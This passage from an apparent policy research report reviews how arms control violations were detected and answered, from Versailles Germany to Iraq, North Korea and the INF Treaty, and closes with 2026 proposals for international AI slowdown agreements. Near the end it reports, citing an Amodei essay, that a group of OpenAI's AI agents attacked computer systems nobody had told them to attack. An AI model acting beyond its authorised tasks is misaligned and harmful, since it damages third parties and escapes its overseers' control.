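A separate deal with the non-party can also help, and its limits don't have to be equal. If C promised to stop at 250 missiles, A and B could keep their cap of 1,000. C would want something in return, perhaps limits on missile defences or on missiles based near its borders. The Arms Control Association proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze initially avoids an argument about the right ratio, but it would stop China's build-up while China is still far behind. Unequal limits can also cause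 resentment, as they did in Japan's navy after 1922.

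## What happened after violations were found

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article in Foreign Affairs called "After Detection—What?" Governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect a secret explosion. Iklé asked what the other side would do once it had detected one. He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

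Iklé thought a violator could often count on its victim's reluctance to act. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, sets out his reasons. The injured government may have other policies that it values more than punishing a past violation. Sanctions are hard to keep up, and they worry cautious governments more than reckless ones. People around the world soon forget violations. A government planning to cheat may therefore expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response.

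Military responses could be restorative or punitive. Restorative measures restore the military balance that would have existed without the treaty. Iklé expected them to deter poorly, because a country caught cheating would be no worse off than before, while one that escaped detection would gain an advantage. Punitive measures, such as a large military build-up, could leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated, but the injured country would have to pay for the build-up and accept a more dangerous rivalry.

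Iklé's coin toss assumes that the violator was gaining nothing from the treaty. For a state that was saving money or gaining security, as in Coe and Vaynman's model, a return to the old rivalry is a real penalty.

### Twelve questions about four cases

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) applies the same twelve questions to Germany after the First World War, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. The questions include what the violator hoped to gain, whether it had accepted the limits willingly, how easy the violation was to hide, who responded, what they tried and why it worked or failed.

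Only the radar case ended with a peaceful correction. Koch and colleagues conclude that a determined violator is very hard to deter, and that a threat of military action may be the most effective way to make one comply. They think the outcome depends most on which side has more at stake. In three of the four cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the other parties cared about stopping it.

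The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, published the study, which is sceptical of arms control. It questions whether the ABM Treaty did much for American security and proposes changing Reagan's maxim "trust but verify" to "verify but still don't trust".

The choice of cases limits the study more than the authors' outlook does. All four cases involve known violations, as the study acknowledges, so they cannot show how often states comply. The study also concludes that authoritarian governments are more likely to cheat, but it examined no state that complied, and Germany was a democracy until 1933. Germany and Iraq had accepted their limits after losing a war, so their cases are weaker evidence about treaties that rivals sign voluntarily.

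### Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Allied inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. But the Allies had asked Germany to set up a liaison committee, which usually learned of "surprise" inspections in advance and often delayed them.

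Germany destroyed nearly all its tanks and heavy artillery, but in December 1924 the inspectors reported that it had rebuilt its banned general staff, was training extra volunteers and still had too much military equipment. Germany also did work that the inspectors missed. From 1925 the arms manufacturer Krupp designed tanks that it called "tractors". Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret air base at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union.

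Britain was the main opponent of a firm response. It worried that pressure would bring down Germany's weak democracy and help the communists, and it did not want France to dominate Europe. France favoured strict enforcement but became unwilling to act without Britain. When the two jointly threatened to occupy German territory in 1920 and 1921, Germany met many of their demands, but the threats may also have deepened German resentment of the treaty. In 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, an industrial region, because Germany had not paid its war reparations. Germany then refused to accept French and Belgian inspectors, and nearly all inspections stopped for most of that year.

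The Allies relaxed after the Locarno treaty of 1925, which seemed to make Germany a partner. They withdrew the inspectors in early 1927, with most of the 1924 complaints unresolved. A month earlier, Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, had told parliament about the secret work with the Soviet Union, but neither Germany nor the Allies changed policy.

Adolf Hitler sped up the secret rearmament after 1933 and openly renounced the limits in March 1935. Britain and France protested but took no action. That June, Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35% the size of Britain's, including submarines, which the Treaty of Versailles had banned.

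Britain put good relations ahead of enforcement, much as Iklé later predicted governments would. Germany's violations in the 1920s were also easy to excuse because no single one changed the military balance, but together they gave Hitler trained officers, tested designs and working arms factories.

### North Korea's repeated agreements

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union would not otherwise supply it with reactors. It had 18 months to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) but took six years. It signed the inspection agreement in January 1992, after the United States decided to remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea. In April 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in breach of that agreement.

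The Agreed Framework of October 1994 ended the dispute for a time. North Korea promised to comply in return for energy supplies and economic benefits. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to persuade North Korea's leaders. North Korea stopped producing plutonium for about eight years but secretly pursued uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The deal collapsed in autumn 2002 after the United States learned of this work, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

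The United States then tried talks that included China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. In September 2005 North Korea again promised to give up its nuclear weapons in exchange for aid. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, left the talks in April 2009 and tested another device a month later.

Koch and colleagues blame the United States for offering new concessions after each provocation, and China for not enforcing strong sanctions. Rewarding provocations probably did weaken American threats. But Koch and colleagues also argue that North Korea's leaders believed their regime was at stake, and if so, tougher sanctions might have failed too. The Agreed Framework still had some value, since it held back one route to the bomb for eight years.

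### How Iraq's secrecy became evidence of guilt

Iraq also accepted limits after a defeat. In April 1991, after a coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, along with its longer-range missiles. Economic sanctions would continue until it complied. The IAEA would inspect the nuclear programme, and a new UN commission would inspect the rest.

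Iraq declared that month that it had no nuclear or biological weapons programme. In June inspectors acting on American intelligence found trucks loaded with equipment for enriching uranium, and Iraqi guards fired into the air to drive the inspectors away. Iraq hid its production of biological weapons for longer. It handed over documents on this work only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995.

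The inspectors destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and oversaw the destruction of almost 700 tons of chemical agent. But the governments behind them disagreed about when to lift sanctions on Iraq. France and Russia, which both had business interests there, wanted to lift them in stages, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. Sanctions also weakened as Iraq exploited a UN programme that let it sell oil to buy food. Its imports rose from about $1 billion a year in the early 1990s to $13.7 billion in 2000.

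In December 1998, after Iraq had again obstructed inspections, the United States and Britain bombed it for 70 hours. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, when Iraq let them back in under threat of invasion. The IAEA reported in February 2003 that it had found no evidence of continuing nuclear work, but the inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons still could not account for some chemical bombs and anthrax.

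The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. They found munitions from the 1980s but no new stockpiles. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991 with no inspectors present. It had also destroyed many of the records that could have confirmed the weapons were gone.

Koch and colleagues think Saddam kept up the appearance of having weapons to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue instead that he obstructed inspectors to protect his regime. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where Saddam lived and to question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded him.

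Coe and Vaynman have the better evidence. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to sites connected with Saddam's security, and on captured recordings he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. If he had mainly wanted to look dangerous to Iran, he would have had just as much reason to block visits to ordinary factories and laboratories.

Fear for the regime may not fully explain Iraq's concealment. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) points out that Iraq had no clear way to get sanctions lifted. Denial kept the sanctions in place, but new admissions also made their removal unlikely, presumably by raising doubts about what else Iraq was hiding. Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials. A Belfer Center notice for a seminar on Braut-Hegghammer's research, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, says that Iraqi officials kept acting as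 if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that when the intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons, they relied almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq had previously hidden weapons so well, analysts did not expect to find direct evidence. By this reasoning, even a long series of clean inspections could not have cleared Iraq.

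The suspicion was reasonable at first, since Iraq had lied repeatedly and Saddam hoped to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. It was a mistake, though, to treat a refusal of access as proof when fear of a coup explained it equally well. Correcting that mistake might not have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) describes a continuing dispute between scholars who think the Bush administration invaded mainly because it feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance.

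### Does cheating ruin arms control?

Koch and colleagues quote the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that states can achieve serious arms control only when they do not need it. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, are more optimistic. They point out that the Soviet Union violated both the ABM Treaty and SALT II, but neither treaty collapsed as a result. The superpowers went on to negotiate the INF Treaty and START while those violations were unresolved. Syria's use of chemical weapons and North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty also did not lead many other states to do the same.

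A treaty can also remain useful after a party cheats. The United States had complained since at least 2010 about Russia's compliance with the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Egel and Vaynman say these flights still gave the United States critical information about Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014. It could share this information without revealing its intelligence methods. The United States gave up the flights when it left the treaty in 2020.

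The other cases partly support this view. In *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), Ford, a State Department official in the first Trump administration, reviewed 35 years of American compliance reports. He found that Russia had consistently kept to its treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, including New START, while it was developing the banned 9M729 missile. The two governments extended New START in 2021, two years after the INF Treaty collapsed. Cheating on one treaty therefore did not stop Russia from complying with another. But Ford also found that Russia cheated more when relations were bad, which is when limits matter most.

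The Krasnoyarsk case supports Egel and Vaynman's argument less than they suggest, because the United States refused to conclude START until the Soviet Union corrected the violation.

A treaty's survival is also a low standard of success. The Biological Weapons Convention stayed in force the whole time the Soviet Union was violating it. In early 2003, inspectors in Iraq provided largely accurate information, but the United States discounted it.

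Egel and Vaynman's most practical suggestion is to write penalties into the treaty. The injured party's only formal response is often to leave, which removes the limits on both sides. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran instead allowed the other parties to restore sanctions while the agreement stayed in force. This let them punish Iran for cheating, but it could not keep them in the deal, and the United States left in 2018.

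### What separated correction from collapse

The table leaves out the overweight Japanese and Italian cruisers because the naval treaties lapsed before any other party forced a correction. Germany's detection lag runs from January 1920, when the Versailles Treaty took effect, to the inspectors' report of December 1924.

| Case | Detection lag | Response lag | Main response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
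| Germany under Versailles | Up to 5 years | About 10 years | Threats, then concessions | Germany renounced the limits |
| Soviet biological weapons | 14 years 7 months | 2½ years, to Yeltsin's ban | Private pressure, conditions on aid | Partial correction |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 2½ to 3 years | 6 years 4 months, to the start of demolition | Refusal to conclude START | Full correction |
| Iraq | 2 months (nuclear); over 4 years (biological) | Months to destroy most weapons; 12 years to confirm it | Sanctions, inspections, air strikes | Disarmament, then invasion |
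| North Korea, plutonium | About 1 year | 1½ years | Sanctions pressure, then aid | Freeze until 2002 |
| North Korea, enrichment | Unknown | About 3 months, to announced withdrawal | End of the 1994 deal | Withdrawal and nuclear tests |
| 9M729 missile | About 6 years | 5 years | Diplomacy, then withdrawal | End of the INF Treaty |

Quick detection did not reliably lead to a good outcome. Inspectors caught Iraq cheating within two months, but the dispute still ended in war. The Soviet biological weapons programme went unproven for more than 14 years, but Russia then admitted its existence and at least partly shut it down.

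Koch and colleagues explain such differences by each side's stakes and resolve, but they seem to infer resolve partly from the result. They judge that Washington and Moscow cared about the radar to a similar degree, then say that American resolve lasted longer. Asking what the violator wanted from its accuser is more useful, because other governments can often find that out before the dispute ends.

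Both Soviet cases fit this explanation. Gorbachev wanted START and Yeltsin wanted American aid, and the United States could withhold either without breaking the violated treaty itself. In the dispute over the 9M729, the United States offered nothing that Russia seemed to value more than the missile.

The violator must also believe that complying will bring the benefit. Hans Blix, who led the UN commission's inspectors in 2002 and 2003, observed that Iraq made concessions when it saw a chance of ending sanctions. Once Saddam decided that the United States would keep the sanctions whatever he did, he had little reason to cooperate.

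A country that wants a benefit may still not return to compliance to get it. North Korea wanted aid and received some, but it valued nuclear weapons more. The Soviet Union had much less to lose by giving up a radar of modest military value.

Pressure is also harder to maintain when many governments must take part. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in restoring Iraq's, because those violations did not threaten them. Koch and colleagues conclude that two-party agreements are easier to enforce, but they base this on a single success, and the INF Treaty and the Agreed Framework collapsed even though each had only two parties.

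Luck also played a part, because Gorbachev and Yeltsin had inherited the programmes they gave up. In Germany, the change of leader made things worse, because Hitler turned a secret violation into an open one.

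## What comparisons across many treaties show about compliance

The case histories so far cover about a dozen treaties. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them somewhat more common than wars between states. Her broad definition includes demilitarised zones and promises to give warning of military exercises. Even so, a dozen famous cases could give a false impression of how often states defect and why, so several researchers have compared larger numbers of agreements.

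### Why famous failures mislead

Historians write about the Krasnoyarsk radar because the Soviet Union broke a treaty by building it. A treaty that both sides quietly keep attracts much less attention, so defection looks more common than it is. Studying only failures also makes their causes hard to identify, because a feature of every failed treaty may be just as common among treaties that lasted. For example, Washington and Moscow distrusted each other when they signed both the INF Treaty, which collapsed, and START, which ran to its scheduled end in 2009.

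Undiscovered violations distort the record in the other direction. A researcher listing treaty violations in 1978 would have recorded none for the Biological Weapons Convention, although the Soviet Union had begun violating it three years earlier. This error is probably largest for treaties on small or dual-use items, since those are the easiest to hide.

States tend to join treaties they already mean to keep, which can make a treaty look much more effective than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 out of 100 states want a certain weapon. The other 80 all sign a ban, and so do five of the 20. If the ban has no effect, all 20 build the weapon. Only five of the 85 members, or 6%, have then built it, compared with all 15 non-members. If the ban had stopped all five of those members, the members' rate would have fallen only from 6% to zero, and most of the difference between members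 and non-members would still come from who chose to join.

Nobody knows how large these errors are in the real record, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Treaties that largely held

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has more than 190 members, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Some members, including Iraq, tried. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* points out that people usually judge the treaty by whether nuclear weapons have spread. By that standard, a country that never wanted a bomb counts as a success, just like one that the treaty stopped.

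The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193 parties. By July 2023 they had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared, under international inspection. That total excludes any undeclared stocks. In March 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury, less than six months after inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. Russia denied the accusation.

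A much smaller agreement has lasted longer. The 1921 convention that keeps military bases off the Åland Islands, Finnish territory between Finland and Sweden, is still in force.

Downs and colleagues' warning about undemanding treaties applies here, since none of these three treaties required great powers to give up a weapon they considered essential. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and by the 1990s most armies saw limited value in poison gas. The Åland Islands' neighbours mainly want to keep rivals from fortifying them.

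### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty change behaviour?

In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein asked whether treaties change how governments behave or merely attract governments that would have behaved the same way anyway. She studied an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments. Much of the rule's apparent effect disappeared once she accounted for differences between the governments that accepted it and those that did not. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins revisited the question that year with another method and still found an effect.

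The same argument applies to nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes several kinds of country that might join the treaty:

- A country with no interest in nuclear weapons joins because membership brings help with civilian nuclear technology and costs it little.
- A country that wants the bomb joins reluctantly, under pressure from allies or for fear of becoming an outcast. Inspections and the threat of sanctions then stop it from building one.
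- A country joins under one government, and a later government regrets it. Leaving would reveal its plans, so it stays.

The treaty constrains only the last two, but a researcher cannot tell the three apart, because every government has a reason to claim that it never wanted nuclear weapons.

Earlier statistical work did not establish whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restrains its members. Of 13 studies that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed in 2016, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

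Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address the selection problem. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this estimate and on other measures. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

Matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure, and a government that secretly wants the bomb tries to leave no evidence of it. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS adds that researchers disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, and that so few countries have built nuclear weapons that reclassifying a handful of cases can change a result. Almost every country has now joined the treaty, so comparisons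 with non-members also depend heavily on earlier decades.

The treaty probably restrained some members, but the figures are not a reliable measure of how many. They also do not separate the treaty's own effect from that of the inspections, alliances and threats that came with it. A new treaty without these might achieve less.

### Weapons that outsiders can recognise

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 military technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. For each, they examined whether an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use, and how widely armed forces and civilian industry use it. A technology needs closer monitoring if its two uses look the same. Wide use makes inspections riskier, because a visitor who comes to check one weapon may learn about many others.

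They answered the first question by considering a technology's physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly states could convert it from civilian to military use. They answered the second by considering its range of uses and cost. Some of the 24 technologies changed over time, so there were 29 cases in total.

| Military use easy to recognise? | Range of uses | Cases | Result |
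|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrow | 2 | Agreements on long-range missiles and on nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Yes | Wide | 16 | Many agreements, for example on warships and aircraft, with limited inspections or none |
| No | Narrow | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but none on early firearms, early rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
| No | Wide | 5 | No workable agreements; the Biological Weapons Convention is the one exception on paper |

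Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone" for arms control. Space technology moved into it over time. The first satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and required no inspections. By the late 1970s, satellites supported ordinary military operations and a growing commercial industry. Spacecraft could also approach and dock with one another, which meant that a craft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage it.

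Between 1978 and 1989, the superpowers held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, and all of them failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States called the shuttle civilian but struggled to prove that it would not attack satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban, and that the disclosures needed to attempt it could create "an unacceptable risk". Poor relations do not fully explain the failure, because the first talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the two governments signed SALT II in June of that year.

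The study has an unusually broad sample and includes negotiations that failed. It is less useful for the present question because it explains whether states reach agreements and what monitoring they accept, not whether they comply afterwards. The coding also leaves room for judgement. Vaynman and Volpe predicted that agreements in the dead zone would fail, and they count the Biological Weapons Convention as support because it had no effective verification. A stricter reader could count the convention's existence as evidence against the prediction.

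Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too, because its military and civilian versions will look alike and both will be widely used. But they left components such as microprocessors out of their sample, so they did not test whether states could agree to limit the chips AI depends on.

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reached a partly similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a survey of past attempts to ban or regulate weapons. They group the causes of success into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible people think it is. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear limit, keep to it and verify it, and on how many countries must take part. This list is wider than that of Vaynman and Volpe, who deliberately set aside the weapon's value. But Scharre and Lamberth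 drew their criteria from the same history they used to illustrate them, so their survey suggests which factors to look for but does not test which matters most.

### Great-power rivals and caps on national forces

One study compares what happened after states signed 22 European agreements on conventional arms, from the peace treaties of 1919 to the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, in which a researcher records which conditions each case meets and software searches for combinations of conditions that go with success or failure. The method suits samples too large for detailed histories and too small for ordinary statistics.

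The author scored each agreement's success from 0 to 1, based on how long it lasted, whether the parties still carry it out, and whether they later went to war and why. Thirteen agreements scored 1, four scored 0, and five fell in between. The author also recorded four conditions: whether the parties included great-power rivals, whether the agreement capped their national forces, whether it demilitarised a particular area, and whether it gave authority to an outside body.

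Great-power rivalry alone did not predict failure. Eight of the 15 agreements between great-power rivals were full successes, compared with five of the seven others. The pattern is much clearer when the agreements are also divided by whether they capped national forces.

| Full successes | With caps on national forces | Without such caps |
|---|---|---|
| Parties included great-power rivals | 2 of 8 | 6 of 7 |
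| No great-power rivals | 1 of 1 | 4 of 6 |

Arms caps between rivals succeeded in two cases, the treaties that followed the Second World War and the 1990 settlement on Germany. The failures and partial failures included the Washington and London naval treaties, the INF Treaty and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

That last treaty shows why a cap can fail even if everyone obeys it. It limited the tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons of two opposing alliances, NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The Warsaw Pact then dissolved and several of its members joined NATO, which ended the balance the treaty had fixed. A revised version signed in 1999 never took effect.

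These results need careful handling, partly because the success score measures durability and peace more than compliance. The 2008 ceasefire in Georgia received the highest possible score, though the author suggests that it is stable partly because Russia controls the territory it wanted. That ceasefire, the 1999 Kosovo agreement and the Minsk agreements met exactly the same conditions, but the Minsk agreements failed completely. The 22 cases also cover only nine of the 16 possible combinations of the four conditions.

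Selection could also explain part of the pattern. A great power gives up much less by keeping troops off an island than by capping its whole navy. Caps on national forces may fail more often because rivals apply caps to the weapons they care about most, not because a cap is a poor design.

### Political change at home

Vaynman's book examines when adversaries sign agreements and how much monitoring they accept. She explains both mainly by domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or large protests, which makes a country's future policy harder for others to predict.

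Suppose state A is 90% sure that state B would cheat, so it sees no point in an agreement. If a new leader takes power in B and A now puts the chance of cheating at 50%, a deal becomes worth trying, but only with intrusive monitoring. Vaynman calls this "risking". Now suppose A is 90% sure that B would cooperate, so an informal understanding is enough. If A's confidence then falls to 50%, it has a reason to "hedge" by putting the understanding in writing, with light monitoring such as an exchange of information.

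The INF Treaty is her main example of risking. American officials were unsure whether Mikhail Gorbachev really wanted limits, and Soviet advisers were studying Ronald Reagan's political troubles at home. Her example of hedging is the Lahore Declaration of February 1999, in which India and Pakistan agreed on measures to reduce nuclear dangers after both countries had changed leaders.

To test the theory more widely, Vaynman built the Adversarial Agreements Dataset. It includes pairs of states that signed nothing, which avoids the mistake of studying only existing agreements. The earlier version, in her 2014 dissertation, covers 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other factors, she found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely. As she had predicted, their effect on monitoring depended on the two states' past relations.

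This evidence covers only whether states signed agreements, not what they did afterward. A dataset of signatures would still count the Lahore Declaration as an agreement, even though India and Pakistan were fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir within months of it.

The case histories suggest that domestic upheaval can also end treaties, as it did in Japan in the early 1930s. Gorbachev's rise, by contrast, helped resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Domestic change therefore seems to make a policy change more likely, but the new policy may either help or harm a treaty.

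The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, also puts domestic politics first. In an analysis of 128 agreements, it argues that the most important factor is whether anyone within a country is willing to take on the burden of keeping an agreement. It acknowledges that it cannot tell from its data who will do so.

### How much verification treaties contain

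Two other analyses of the Uppsala data cover verification. They describe what treaties provide for and do not measure whether states complied. Both came from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, attended by about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states report. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The lowest level has no oversight and is the largest group, with about 50 agreements, or nearly 40% of the total.

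Tefera and colleagues call this a fragile political choice, but their data do not show that it is fragile because they did not compare how long agreements at each level lasted. An agreement "with no oversight" may also rely on national technical means, as many successful limits on visible weapons have.

Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. They combined six features:

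- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
- whether inspections happen automatically
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether the inspectors are independent
- whether the treaty provides for national technical means

Miars and colleagues chose the weights themselves and gave the most to the first two features. On average, agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher than the rest. But there were large exceptions, which they think politics explains better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks from the other, whereas agreements among many states tended to have weaker ones.

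| Agreement | Verification score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| START (1991) | 58.69 | Ran to its scheduled end in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 56.84 | Russia suspended its part in 2023; expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 53.74 | The United States accused Russia of a violation and left in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 | The United States left in 2018 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.82 | Secret Soviet violation; still in force |
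| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 17.35 | Still in force |

A party left or suspended three of the four agreements with the highest verification scores. Vaynman argues that states insist on intrusive monitoring when they expect deception, so the strictest rules appear in the most troubled relationships. The pattern therefore does not show that verification causes treaties to fail, and comparing scores with outcomes would make verification look less useful than it is.

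Some of the scores are also questionable. The Antarctic Treaty lets its leading members inspect any station at any time, but it scored slightly lower than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no routine inspections.

### Which predictors have support

The next table separates evidence on whether states sign treaties from evidence on whether they later comply with them or stay in them. The judgements of how strong the evidence is draw on both the comparative studies and the case histories.

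| Predictor | Signing an agreement | Complying or staying |
|---|---|---|
| The limited item is easy to see and recognise | Fairly strong: 29 cases in Vaynman and Volpe | Mixed: violations come to light sooner, but states still commit them |
| The parties are great-power rivals | Little tested | Weak alone; moderate when the agreement caps national forces |
| Each side gains enough from the deal | Moderate: case histories, and Scharre and Lamberth's survey | Moderate: case histories only |
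| Domestic politics changes | Fairly strong: Vaynman's dataset | Moderate, but the change can help or harm |
| Threats grow from states outside the treaty | Little tested | Strong in a few cases; no large comparison |

The Krasnoyarsk dispute suggests that the balance of benefits may be the most important predictor of compliance, but it is also the hardest to measure. Researchers often infer what a government valued from what it did, as Koch and colleagues seem to do. An explanation built that way will fit almost any outcome.

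There is clear evidence in particular cases that outside threats lead countries to leave treaties. For example, five European countries left the landmine ban after Russia invaded Ukraine. But none of the comparisons described here measures how often such threats arise without any country leaving.

The studies also disagree about why the superpowers could agree on missile limits in 1972 after failing to in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between Soviet missiles and space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. It later put its missiles in hardened underground silos, while its space rockets grew larger and stayed on well-known launch pads. The satellites and the rockets changed within a few years of each other, and each change probably made the other more useful, so we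 cannot tell from this one case which mattered more.

Vaynman and Volpe treat the naval treaties as evidence that rivals can agree to limit a visible weapon without inspections. In the comparison of European agreements, however, the Washington Treaty scores only 0.4 and the London treaties score zero, because they did not last and war followed. These findings are compatible, because visibility helped the powers reach an agreement and keep most of its terms but could not make Japan want to renew it.

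The evidence on the number of parties also conflicts. Koch and colleagues think two-party agreements are easier to enforce, and Miars and colleagues find that they have the strictest verification. Yet the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START have ended, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, with more than 190 members each, remain in force. A large treaty can survive the loss of one member and often requires little of most of the others, whereas the superpowers used two-party treaties to limit the weapons they relied on most.

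## Proposed AI slowdown agreements and how cheating on them could be detected

No treaty yet limits AI development the way the naval treaties limited battleships. By December 2026, leading AI companies had said they wanted to slow down, the United States and China had agreed to talk, and Britain had proposed shared principles. The most detailed plans for limits and inspections come from researchers.

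### What the companies promised

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next AI models. A group of OpenAI's AI agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

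1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including some way of verifying it.

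Anthropic committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that the industry should slow down and also promised access for outside evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay in general terms. The definite promises were therefore about access. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) questioned whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

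A company can change a pledge like this without notice. The companies also have strong reasons to keep going. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. Amodei himself accepted that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. Evaluators inside American companies would give Beijing little information it could trust, and Wagman points out that they solve a problem within a company rather than between rival states.

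Governments could turn the pledges into domestic law, though US law would not bind China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to slow down. In November, Amodei (2026) followed his essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation.

### What the governments have done

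Trump and Xi met in Washington for three days in late September. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, but Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

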